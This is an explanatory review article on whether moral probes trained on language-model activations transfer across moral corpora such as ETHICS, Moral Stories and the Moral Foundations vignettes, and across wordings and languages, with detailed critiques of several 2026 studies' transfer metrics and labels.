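# Do moral probes in language models transfer across datasets, phrasings and languages?

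## What a moral probe is and how its transfer is measured

A moral probe is a small classifier that predicts a moral label for a text from a language model's internal state as the model processes it. The label might be whether the act in the text is acceptable, or whether it concerns fairness or loyalty. Researchers train probes to find out what information about a text the model's internal state contains, separately from the answers it generates when prompted. A probe that works on one set of sentences may have learned to detect their moral content, or something that correlates with it in that set, such as particular words. To try to tell which, researchers run transfer tests, in which they train the probe on one kind of text and test it, unchanged, on another.

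### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". A token's list at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

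A probe needs one vector per sentence. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the activations of all the tokens. The choice could affect transfer, because the last token of a prompt often belongs to a fixed question rather than the scenario, while an average includes every word, including any morally loaded one.

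Call that vector h. The most common probe is logistic regression, which Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, write as

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y = 1 means one of the two labels, say "acceptable". The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, w · h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a single offset. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and leaves the language model unchanged. The score of a new sentence is s = w · h + b, where h comes from running the sentence through the model and reading the same layer. A score above zero means the probability of y = 1 is above one half. Dividing w by its length gives a direction in activation space, ŵ = w / ‖w‖.

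The other method needs no training at all. One averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

v = mean of h over class A − mean of h over class B, with v̂ = v / ‖v‖ and s = v̂ · h

The score is the sentence's position along the line joining the two averages. It has no natural zero, so researchers have to pick a cutoff, such as the midpoint between the averages.

The difference of averages and logistic regression can give very different directions. Suppose the classes lie 2 units apart along one axis, where sentences scatter by 10, and 1 unit apart along a second axis, where they scatter by 0.1. The difference of averages points mostly along the first axis. Logistic regression points almost entirely along the second, because it separates the training examples cleanly. If that clean separation comes from a quirk of the training corpus, the logistic regression probe will rely on the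 quirk.

### The moral corpora and what their labels mean

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 English examples in five parts. The benchmark excludes real dilemmas and items on which annotators disagreed.

| Part of ETHICS | Example item | What the label records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice | A claim of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", such as (an invented case) "I deserve a refund because the lamp arrived broken" | Whether the claim, or a reason for treating someone differently, is reasonable |
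| Deontology | Someone asked to walk a dog replies that it had a walk 30 minutes ago | Whether the excuse, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable |
| Virtue | Eric holds the elevator door for a running man; trait: "polite" | Whether the trait fits the behaviour |
| Utilitarianism | Eating an apple that turns out sour, against eating a laundry pod | Which of the two is more pleasant for the person |
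| Commonsense | "I broke into a building" | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done it |

Only the commonsense part of ETHICS directly labels whether an act is wrong. In the virtue part, the label is positive when a trait matches the behaviour described, as "rude" does when Eric presses the close-door button, so a probe trained on it predicts whether the two match. The utilitarian part has no labels for single scenarios, so Xu and colleagues show the model both scenarios as options A and B, in random order, and set y = 1 when A is the more pleasant one. Their utilitarian probe therefore predicts the position of the more pleasant scenario. Moving a probe between parts of ETHICS changes the meaning of the label as well as the subject matter.

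*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) labels actions by whether they follow a stated norm. It contains 12,000 stories of seven sentences each: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, the norm is that people keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. In the moral action he walks her on the leash for an hour, and in the immoral one he lets her run free. Letting a dog run free isn't wrong in itself, so "immoral" here means that the action breaks the stated norm. The writers were told to avoid morally charged words when describing the actions.

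*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Annotators rated each underlying action on a five-step scale from bad to good and also marked legality, cultural pressure and the moral foundations involved. The judgments come from English-speaking North America. To get yes-or-no labels from this corpus, researchers have to choose a cutoff on the scale. They also have to give the probe the action without the rule, because the word "rude" reveals the label.

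Those foundations come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and the others as binding people into groups. Psychologists used the theory to write the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 132 one-sentence scenes in which somebody violates one foundation and, as far as possible, no other. In a fairness item, a boy skips to the front of a queue because his friend works there. In *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a survey that used 21 of the vignettes, respondents rated such acts from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). A few further scenes, such as someone drinking coffee with a spoon, break a convention without being immoral and serve as controls.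 Word lists such as the Moral Foundations Dictionary sort vocabulary by foundation, with "betray", for example, listed under violations of loyalty.

Every moral vignette describes something bad, so the foundation labels distinguish only moral categories, not good from bad. Yu and colleagues compute their care direction by taking the average activation for the care scenes and subtracting the average for either the other foundations' scenes or the convention-breaking scenes. Reblitz-Richardson instead trains probes to distinguish each foundation's sentences from matched neutral ones, so his probes learn whether a sentence contains that kind of moral content.

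### Measures of transfer, and their blind spots

The simplest measure is accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is the share of new examples the probe classifies correctly using the cutoff from training. This measure doesn't distinguish a probe that orders acts wrongly from one whose scores have all shifted. Suppose acceptable acts in the training corpus score between 2.5 and 3.5 and unacceptable ones between 0.5 and 1.5, with the cutoff at 2. In a second corpus with longer sentences, every score is 1.6 lower. The probe then classifies every act as unacceptable and gets 50% on a balanced test, although it still scores every acceptable act above every unacceptable one.

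AUROC measures the ordering as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. In this case it equals 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction sorts the new examples backwards. AUROC does not show whether the cutoff has changed. Here it has, and someone using the probe on the second corpus would need labelled examples from it to find the new cutoff.

AUROC compares any positive with any negative, across topics. Pairwise ranking accuracy compares each example only with its own partner, so whatever the two share cancels out. Hendrycks and colleagues score the utilitarian part of ETHICS this way: a model assigns each scenario a number U, and it is right when the pleasanter scenario gets the higher number. The price is that nothing ties the pairs to one another. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa-large ordered 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, yet it put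 the death of everyone on Earth above being in a severe car accident. (For justice, deontology and virtue they use a harsher count, in which a model must get a whole group of related items right. Chance is 6% to 8% there, so their 56.7% on justice is not comparable with a probe's 56.7%.)

With several corpora, researchers can train a probe on each, test it on all of them and record the accuracies in a transfer matrix, with training sets in rows and test sets in columns. Xu and colleagues do this for the five parts of ETHICS. The matrix need not be symmetric. A low entry can mean that the probe transfers poorly or that the test corpus is hard for any probe, so the fair comparison is with the diagonal entry in the same column, where the probe was trained and tested on the same corpus. Each matrix covers probes from a single layer. Xu and colleagues use the layer at 65% of the model's depth,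 where they found that cross-corpus generalisation peaked.

Cosine similarity compares two probe directions without using test sentences, and for unit vectors it equals ŵ₁ · ŵ₂. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Reblitz-Richardson found a mean of 0.26 among his six foundation directions, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A cosine of 0.26 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are still mostly distinct.

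A probe's direction can be unreliable even when its accuracy is steady. Each of those six probes had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions separate the classes equally well. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson redraws the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refits the probe each time and compares the new direction with the original. He counts the direction as stable if the mean cosine is above 0.8. Without such a check, a low cosine between probes trained on two corpora may be sampling noise. A low cosine also doesn't rule out transfer, because two weight vectors can differ mainly along axes on which real sentences hardly vary.

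Calibration error measures how far a probe's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A probe that is always 95% confident but right 55% of the time has an error of 0.40. A probe that assigns 50% to every item on a balanced test has an error of zero, so calibration error is of little use without accuracy. It also describes only the probe, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that whether the language model itself represents any uncertainty is a separate question.

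### Why high accuracy on the training corpus is not enough

With 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin flip. Testing on unseen sentences exposes this, but the probe can still score well by memorising words that appear in both the training and test sentences. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this effect with control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict those labels. The language model cannot have learned the arbitrary labels, so accuracy on them reflects what the probe memorised. Only the margin by which accuracy on the real task exceeds this is evidence that the model represents the real property.

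Xu and colleagues used no control tasks. They reasoned that a probe relying on generic surface cues would transfer equally well everywhere, so uneven transfer would point to real ethical structure. This inference is weak because surface cues can also produce uneven transfer if two parts of a benchmark share a cue that the other three lack.

A more direct check is a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only which words occur and whose accuracy a probe has to beat. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports both accuracies for minimal pairs like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probe averaged about 0.94 across layers after only 4,000 steps of the model's training and later levelled off at 0.96. The lexical baseline reached 0.86, so most of the probe's accuracy can be achieved from vocabulary alone.

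Classifiers can also use shortcuts other than individual words. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on Moral Stories, and it got 79–84% right from the action alone, depending on how they split the data. Adding the action's consequence, without the norm or the situation, raised this to 98–99%, which they attributed to the writers' tendency to give moral actions good consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove easy cues by keeping the test items on which two small models did worst. BERT-base's score on commonsense morality fell from 86.5% to 48.7%. Some of that drop comes from the filtering, because one of the two small models was a compressed BERT, so the filter selected for BERT's mistakes. Both studies used fine-tuned models rather than probes, but a probe trained on the same items could use the same shortcuts.

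Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 200 harder pairs in which the verb stays the same and a milder word decides the moral judgement. For example, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother, or to humiliate him. A word-count classifier scored only 0.63 on these pairs. He sorted them into four constructions, trained on three and tested on the fourth, which shares almost no deciding words with the others. The probe scored 0.848 and the word-count classifier 0.598. He concludes that the model gets moral valence from context. The result rules out a probe that has memorised particular words, but the probe could still be tracking pleasant against unpleasant meaning, since "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative and a word-count baseline treats them as unrelated. A baseline built on averaged word vectors, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues ran on ETHICS, would have been a harder test.

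### What researchers change between training and test

Published tests change at least one of four things, and usually more than one. A new corpus has different topics, sentence lengths and formats, and often a different meaning for the label. The wording of the prompt may change too. Xu and colleagues ask "Is this morally acceptable?" after a commonsense scenario and "Is this scenario just?" after a justice one, so their matrix varies the template along with the corpus.

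A cleaner test changes only the wording. The researcher paraphrases the sentence or swaps the template around it, but keeps the act and its label the same. A third group of tests adds other text before an unchanged scenario and question. In each case a drop in accuracy is hard to explain, because a probe can fail even when the model still represents the concept.

The last change is to the language, and the label needs checking here because it may change too. The survey of pro-choice and pro-life women used a loyalty vignette in which the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans; the translated version changed him to the Polish ambassador in Germany. Culture can also shift the answers without any translation. When Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking annotators in India relabel the commonsense test items, the majority verdicts matched the original labels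 93.9% of the time, and they suspected that misread idioms caused many of the mismatches.

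## Tests that switch the moral corpus

The most direct way to test transfer is to train a probe on one moral dataset and run it on another. Xu and colleagues did this with every pairing of the five parts of ETHICS in six models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen-2.5-72B.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the probes did well on the part of the dataset they were trained on, with accuracy reaching about 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Accuracy dropped when they were tested on other parts. The deontology probe got 67% on virtue, and the commonsense probe got 51% on justice, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues infer that the model does not collapse ethics into a single good/bad dimension. If it did, they argue, every probe would find that dimension and all the probes would transfer about equally well.

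### What a single good/bad dimension would predict

That argument only works if the labels in all five parts follow moral valence equally closely, and they don't. Even if a model had a single valence dimension from which a probe could read exactly how good or bad a text's content is, the probe's accuracy would still vary from part to part.

| Part of ETHICS | Question put to the model | How a perfect valence score would do |
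| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense | "Is this morally acceptable?" | Very well, because the label is a verdict on the act |
| Justice | "Is this scenario just?" | Unclear, because the label depends on whether a reason supports a claim |
| Deontology | "Should this scenario occur?" | Unclear, because the label depends on whether an excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Virtue | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" | Near chance, because bad traits fit bad behaviour just as good traits fit good behaviour |
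| Utilitarianism | "Which is preferable?" | At chance, because swapping options A and B reverses the label and leaves the content the same |

The clearest example is the utilitarian row, where swapping the sour apple and the laundry pod flips the label without making the prompt as a whole better or worse. A score for overall goodness therefore gets one version right and the other wrong. A probe that has learned to find the position of the nicer option can't be expected to do well on justice or commonsense.

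So a single valence dimension also predicts an uneven transfer matrix, and the unevenness can't be used to rule it out. (It is no evidence for such a dimension either.)

The justice label is about reasons, so the commonsense-to-justice failure may count less against the single dimension than it seems to. It looks like the worse of the two published figures because both labels sound like moral verdicts. But "I deserve a refund because the lamp arrived broken" is a reasonable claim about something going wrong, while "I deserve a refund because I love the lamp" is an unreasonable claim about something going well. A probe that had learned to tell pleasant events from unpleasant ones would get this invented pair backwards. Having people rate the real justice items for plain acceptability could show how many behave like this.

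The 0.67 accuracy from deontology to virtue is hard to interpret without knowing the class balance of the test set. Each virtue scenario in ETHICS comes with five candidate traits, of which one fits, so a classifier that always answers "doesn't fit" gets 80% of single items right. If Xu and colleagues kept that proportion in the test set, 0.67 is worse than the constant answer. It could come from a probe that gets two thirds of each class right, which would be real transfer, or from one that spots 10% of the fitting traits and rejects 81% of the others, which is worse than guessing. If they balanced the test set, 0.67 is a modest success. They weighted the two classes equally in training but don't give the balance of the virtue test set. The same doubt applies to the 95% that virtue probes reach on virtue items.

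The prompts also share an ending unrelated to morality. All five templates finish by asking for answer (A) or (B), and Xu and colleagues read the activation at the last token, just before the model answers. A probe there can learn which letter is coming. Their follow-up experiment suggests this, because adding the probe directions to the activations while the model ran changed its preference between A and B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. Probes could then transfer between two parts simply because the model answers both sets of questions well and the letters mean the same thing in both. This is probably not the full explanation, since commonsense probes should then have worked on justice too, unless the model answers the justice questions badly. But it could explain some of the transfer from deontology to virtue without any shared ethical content.

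Which transfers fail also depends on the model. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on the other parts score near chance on virtue, including the deontology probe, which succeeded in Llama. Virtue is isolated in almost the same way in the two Qwen models, which have 7 and 72 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the commonsense probe fails on every other part. Xu and colleagues suggest that Chinese ideas of common sense may explain the DeepSeek result, but Qwen also comes from a Chinese developer, Alibaba, and the part isolated in its models is virtue. Transfer is uneven in all six models, and the differences between the labels would make it uneven in any model.

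These figures are also close to the best case for transfer. Transfer peaked at the layer 65% of the way through the model, and in Gemma-3-4B it had fallen sharply by 94%.

### Confident failures

The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed to transfer. Xu and colleagues report calibration errors above 0.4 for probes moved to another part of ETHICS. For a probe that is right 51% of the time, an error of 0.4 means an average confidence of around 91%. They attribute this confidence to how closely an activation resembles the training examples, which implies that the parts of ETHICS share features that trigger confident predictions even where those predictions are wrong.

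Logistic regression's confidence depends only on the score, which measures how far the activation lies from the boundary in the direction of w, and not on how closely the activation resembles the training data. An activation unlike anything in the training data can therefore get a confidence of 99.9% if it lies far enough from the boundary.

Changing the question could do this by itself, by shifting every score. Suppose that acceptable acts score +3 and unacceptable acts −3 under the training question (95% confidence either way), and that the new question adds 6 to both. The probe then calls everything acceptable. On a balanced test, its accuracy is 50%, its average confidence is about 98%, and its calibration error is about 0.48, although its AUROC is still 1. Reporting AUROC for each cell of the matrix would show whether this has happened, and would require no new model runs.

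The miscalibration matters for anyone who wants to use a probe as a monitor, because they can't tell from its confidence that it has stopped working on new text. This is true whether the cause is a shift or a deeper problem.

Xu and colleagues have a further argument that the confident disagreements mean something. They ran the deontology and utilitarian probes on the same scenarios and computed a conflict score:

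C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the two probes assign, and each c is a confidence, equal to 2|p − 0.5|. The score is high only when both confidences are high and the probes disagree. The researchers then sampled high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios and drew ten answers from the model for each. Answers varied more in high-conflict scenarios, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers argue that the probes' confidence shouldn't predict behaviour if it were an artefact of training.

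The correlation may well be real, but it need not reflect a conflict between two ethical theories. The utilitarian probe predicts which of two options is more pleasant, so its output has no clear meaning for a scenario with no second option. A confusing scenario could also both disrupt the probes' outputs and make the model's answers less stable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty. After a test with paraphrased scenarios, they also acknowledge that their probes depend partly on the surface wording of ETHICS.

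### Holding out one source at a time

A better design would ask the same kind of question about scenarios from several corpora and leave one corpus out of the training. For *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) built a dataset that makes this possible. The scenarios come from Moral Stories, Social Chemistry 101 and the commonsense and deontology parts of ETHICS. Shi paired each scenario with either a rule question or a consequence question. A rule question cites a norm, typically starting "Given the social rule that". A consequence question typically reads "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"

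The dataset combines two question styles, rule and consequence, with two verdicts, acceptable and unacceptable. Each of the four combinations has 180 training examples, so detecting one property doesn't help a probe predict the other. Shi trained a style probe and a verdict probe in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the style direction correlate at 0.90 with style and 0.03 with verdict, while scores along the verdict direction correlate at 0.86 with verdict and 0.02 with style. Both probes classified all 240 unseen items from the same sources correctly.

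Shi then trained the probe on three of the sources and tested it on 60 items from the fourth. This test used only the style probe, so it measures whether a direction that separates rule questions from consequence questions carries over to new scenarios. It does not measure whether a direction for good and bad carries over.

| Source left out of training | Accuracy of the style probe | Cosine with the direction trained on all four sources |
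| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Moral Stories | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| ETHICS commonsense | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| ETHICS deontology | 0.517 | 0.835 |

Shi reports a mean accuracy of 0.967 for these results, but this leaves out the deontology row. Including it lowers the mean to 0.854. The deontology failure is informative because it is the only case in which the wording of the questions really changed. In the other three sources, the held-out scenarios still use nearly the same question template. For example, a probe trained on "Considering the outcomes" in Moral Stories is tested on nearly the same words in ETHICS commonsense. In the deontology items, both styles of question open with "Given that" and an excuse, and they differ only at the end. One asks whether the excuse justifies setting aside a rule, and the other asks whether the circumstances make the act acceptable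 despite a prohibition. A probe that had learned to treat "Given" as the mark of a rule question would label every item a rule question and get half right, which is close to the 31 of 60 that Shi's probe got right.

Even the two perfect scores may be weak evidence. Shi says every scenario has both a rule question and a consequence question, but also concedes that style is partly predictable from source, because the design does not balance the two styles within each source. In the paper's sample items, Social Chemistry appears only with a rule question and ETHICS commonsense only with a consequence question. A plausible reason is that commonsense items come with no norm to put into a rule question. If the full dataset follows the same pattern, the two perfect scores come from tests in which every item has the same label, and a constant answer would also score 1.000. Counting the question styles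 in each source would show whether the full dataset follows this pattern.

Shi reads the cosine of 0.835 in the deontology row as a sign that the direction is stable even where the probe fails. But the two directions share most of their training data, since one comes from all four sources and the other from three of them. They would be similar even if the fourth source had nothing in common with the rest.

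One can put a rough number on this. Suppose the directions were differences of class averages, with four sources of equal size. Let v₃ be the difference computed from the three training sources and v₄ the difference computed from the held-out source alone. Then the full direction is

v = ¾v₃ + ¼v₄

If v₃ and v₄ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between v and v₃ is 0.75 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95. A cosine of 0.95 would therefore be compatible with v₃ and v₄ sharing no structure. Shi used logistic regression, for which the number would differ, but the overlap inflates the cosine in the same way. The cosine also seems to be a poor guide to transfer, since Social Chemistry has the lowest cosine in the table but perfect accuracy.

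A useful test would compare a direction trained on deontology alone with one trained on the remaining sources. Cosines can be much lower when the two directions share no training sentences. For example, Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of 0.26 between probes for different moral foundations. Dropping a random quarter of the data instead of a whole source would show how much of the change is sampling noise.

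Shi reports no test on a held-out source for the verdict direction, the one closest to moral valence. The dataset includes 220 items from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, set aside to test transfer to law, but none of the results use them. The closest result is for the style probe, which scored 0.594 on 32 newly worded items, half of them legal.

Leaving out one source at a time is a good way to find corpus-specific cues, and it would have helped explain the verdict probe's perfect accuracy on familiar sources. Shi already had the activations to do it. Qwen2.5-7B itself gave the right verdict on only 61% of the same kind of items. The model may contain the information and still answer badly, since it was heavily biased towards "unacceptable" and gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the items. But the probe may also have found a cue in how the items were put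 together. Emelin and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier got only 79–84% on Moral Stories from the actions alone, although it lacked the norm that Shi's rule questions supply.

### From vignettes to Reddit comments

Most moral corpora consist of short sentences written to illustrate a moral point. Yu and colleagues tested directions built from such sentences on text that people had written for their own purposes. They used GPT-5-mini, with human review, to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to a little over 200 scenes per foundation, plus a similar number that merely break a convention. These last scenes served as the contrast for every foundation. They then measured where posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which human annotators had labelled by foundation, fell along the matching direction. They kept only posts with a single label and high annotator confidence, which should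 have made the task easier.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues describe the separation between morally labelled posts and the non-moral baseline as clear. It was largest for care, at 1.71, followed by sanctity, at 0.90. These figures are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one group's scores would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. Raw distances grow when activations get larger, as they do in later layers. In an early version of the paper, Yu and colleagues took the sharp rise in the last few layers to mean that the model's agreement with human labels was strongest there. In a later revision, which covers 14 models, they warn against that reading and divide each distance by the spread of scores within the groups.

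After that correction, the separation is weak. Among the seven base models (those without instruction training), the median separation was 0.385 standard deviations for authority, the most separable foundation, and 0.239 for loyalty, the least separable. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.611 and 0.562, not far above chance. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best single cutoff would sort about 58% of authority posts and baseline posts correctly. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.661 across the five foundations.

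Even these numbers are somewhat inflated. For each model and foundation, Yu and colleagues discarded the layers where the direction pointed the wrong way, then picked the layer with the largest separation on the same Reddit posts they used for measurement. A random direction would usually score above 0.5 too if its layer were chosen this way from dozens. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and measuring on the other half would remove this advantage.

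In Qwen2.5-7B the directions pointed the right way for all five foundations, but in the larger Qwen2.5 models they were often reversed in the middle layers. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the fairness and sanctity directions were reversed even at the late layers where separation peaked, so posts about fairness looked less like the fairness vignettes than non-moral posts did. A direction that reverses when the text changes is more misleading than one that falls to chance, because a detector using it would flag the wrong posts.

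Several things changed at once between the vignettes and Reddit. The expanded vignettes are single sentences of 12 to 15 words on average, and all of them describe a violation. Reddit comments are usually longer, express opinions, and can invoke loyalty by praising it as well as by condemning a traitor. The baseline also changed, from vignettes about people breaking conventions to posts with no moral content. And since the method uses only the last token, its results depend on how a comment ends. Yu and colleagues did check the tone of the vignettes with a word-based sentiment score. The moral scenes were not generally more negative than the conventional ones, so the directions probably don't just measure unpleasant vocabulary.

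The vignette directions carry a little information about Reddit posts, but far too little to classify them. The models may still contain the information needed to do so. A probe trained on Reddit posts and tested on other Reddit posts would show how much of it a linear classifier can find, and without that figure we can't measure how much is lost in transfer. If even that probe got only 65%, an AUROC of 0.611 would be a fairly good result.

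### How much of the loss comes from the labels

The best achievable score on Reddit is probably low. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects 16 labelled datasets of morals and values and compares two kinds of text classifier on them: models fine-tuned on some of the datasets, and general models prompted to identify which moral categories apply. On Reddit, the paper's prompt for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reached an F1 of 0.43 for authority and 0.38 for sanctity, two to three times the score of an earlier prompting method. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1, and rare categories tend to lower it.) GPT-4o-mini has a good grasp of what authority means, so scores this low suggest that the labels are hard for anyone to recover from the text.

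A prompted model is useful here because nobody trained it on any of the corpora being compared. When its score drops from one dataset to another, the cause has to be harder texts, noisier labels or a different definition of the label in the second dataset, rather than learned quirks of the first.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues shows how large such a drop can be. They used two test sets from a dataset of answers labelled by moral foundation, one with reworded versions of the original items and one with items from a different domain. Prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 0.91 on the reworded items and 0.60 on the items from the other domain, where no other classifier they tried did better. The same drop in a probe would look like a failure to transfer, but the prompted model had no training corpus, so a switch away from one can't explain its drop. Chen and colleagues don't say how much of the drop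 comes from the labels and how much from the texts.

The results for liberty suggest more directly that the labels are part of the problem. On the vignettes, the prompted model identified violations of liberty with an F1 of 0.97, making a single mistake. It scored much lower on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral rules of thumb, but still beat human annotators. If people reproduce the official labels less accurately than a model does, those labels are an unreliable standard. Chen and colleagues give an example: "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships." The model marked this as concerning liberty, but it isn't officially labeled that way. A probe that agreed with the model would be marked wrong, even if it represented liberty very well.

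Training on one corpus can still hurt performance on others. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on tweets, news and Reddit comments and tested it on four other corpora. With 50 or 300 training examples, it often did worse on the new corpora than the same model without fine-tuning, especially for sanctity and loyalty. With 30,000 examples it did better for most foundations, but the plain prompt was still the best method in 12 of 20 combinations of corpus and foundation. These results don't apply directly to probes, because fine-tuning changes the model and probing doesn't. But probes are usually trained on very small datasets, which makes it easy for them to learn patterns peculiar to those datasets.

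In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin drew on their training as philosophers to relabel 100 random items from each of the three parts of ETHICS named after moral theories, and found a considerable proportion of poor items or wrong labels. They also doubt that the parts represent the theories they are named after. Virtue ethicists, for instance, treat virtues as basic and explain other moral notions in terms of them, but deciding whether "polite" describes somebody who holds a door only requires knowing what "polite" means. These problems are another reason not to interpret a failed transfer between the deontology and virtue parts as a gap between two ethical frameworks inside the model.

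Random labeling errors in a corpus limit the accuracy of every probe tested on it, so comparing a transferred probe with one trained on that corpus mostly corrects for them. But differences in what the labels mean lower only the transferred probe's accuracy. Suppose the standards behind two corpora would give the same label to 80% of acts. A probe that follows the first standard perfectly then gets 80% on the second corpus. A probe that follows it 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 74% even though it detects the same property equally well in both corpora.

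Finding the real figure would require labelling a few hundred items from the test corpus by the rules of the training corpus. The relabelling that Hendrycks and colleagues commissioned in India doesn't provide it, because it applied the same standard to the same items again. An easier check is to put the test questions to the language model and report its accuracy beside the probe's. If Llama-3.3-70B also gets only about half of the justice items right when asked, the commonsense probe's 0.51 is weak evidence about transfer. If it gets 90% right, the model has information about justice that the probe's direction doesn't capture.

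## Tests that change the wording

Moving a probe to another corpus changes the topic, and often the meaning of the label, along with the wording. Some researchers have kept the kind of judgment fixed and changed only how the sentences are built or phrased. In the mildest test, researchers train a probe on some sentence patterns and test it on another. A harder test uses newly written questions. In the strictest, researchers reword a scenario that the probe has already classified, so the act and its correct label stay the same.

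### Held-out sentence constructions

Reblitz-Richardson wrote his 200 harder pairs by hand, in four groups of 50. The two sentences in each pair share at least 60% of their content words. He banned 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" and "torture", so that no single word would reveal the answer.

| Construction | Sentence labelled moral | Change in the immoral version | Accuracy of word counts |
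| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | He invited the new colleague to lunch to make her feel welcome | "unwelcome" | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger | "wealthy" | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe | "hurt" | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent prisoner | "guilty" | 0.57 |

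The last column shows scores for a classifier that only counts words, trained and tested on pairs of the same construction. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts any score below 0.5 from 1 (0.43 becomes 0.57), so guessing would average about 0.54 on 100 sentences. Counting words is therefore hardly better than guessing on role reversal.

In the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe averaged 0.848 on the construction left out of its training. Scores for the individual constructions were between 0.80 and 0.91, with role reversal near the bottom at 0.81. A probe trained and tested on all four constructions together, with each pair kept entirely in the training set or the test set, scored 0.858. The average was therefore only 0.01 lower on an unseen construction, a gap well within sampling error because each held-out construction has only 100 sentences.

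Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on 37 copies of the model saved early in its training. At step 0, when the weights are still random, transfer was 0.55, about chance. It rose to 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and 0.82 around step 9,000, then barely changed. Step 0 is a useful control because random weights still give different words different activations, so a probe that only needed to tell words apart could have worked there. The transfer must depend on something the model learned from text.

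### Moral valence or pleasant tone

The model could still have learned only the pleasant or unpleasant tone of the deciding words. The timing fits this explanation, since a sentiment probe trained on pairs like "excellent food" and "terrible food" already averaged 0.79 at step 2,000, when transfer between the moral constructions was just beginning.

The target pairs are evidence against the simplest version of this, in which the probe scores only the tone of the deciding word. In these pairs, the unpleasant word is on the moral side. Giving bread to a hungry stranger is kind, but "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy". The other published target pair follows the same pattern, with a coat going to a "shivering child" or a "bored heir". A probe that scored only the word's tone would get such pairs backwards and fall below 0.5, but the lowest score on any held-out construction was 0.80.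 If the two published pairs are typical of the 50, the tone of single words can't explain the transfer. The tone of the whole sentence still could, since a sentence about feeding the hungry is heart-warming overall.

Reblitz-Richardson treats role reversal as the decisive case because the same components appear on both sides, but neither of the two pairs he prints reverses any roles. One swaps "innocent" for "guilty". In the other, a senator's amendment either protects whistleblowers from retaliation or exposes them to it, and the word "protect" also distinguishes the two sentences in one of the printed motive pairs. An invented example of a real reversal is "The court fined the firm to repay the workers" and "The court fined the workers to repay the firm". Both sentences contain the same words, so neither word counts nor the tones of individual words can distinguish them.

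Some of the labels are also odd. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner is taking a bribe, even if the prisoner is innocent, and giving bread to a wealthy stranger is somewhat pointless but hardly immoral. The labels seem to depend on whether the outcome is good for someone who deserves it, which is close to moral valence but also to how pleasant the sentence is to read.

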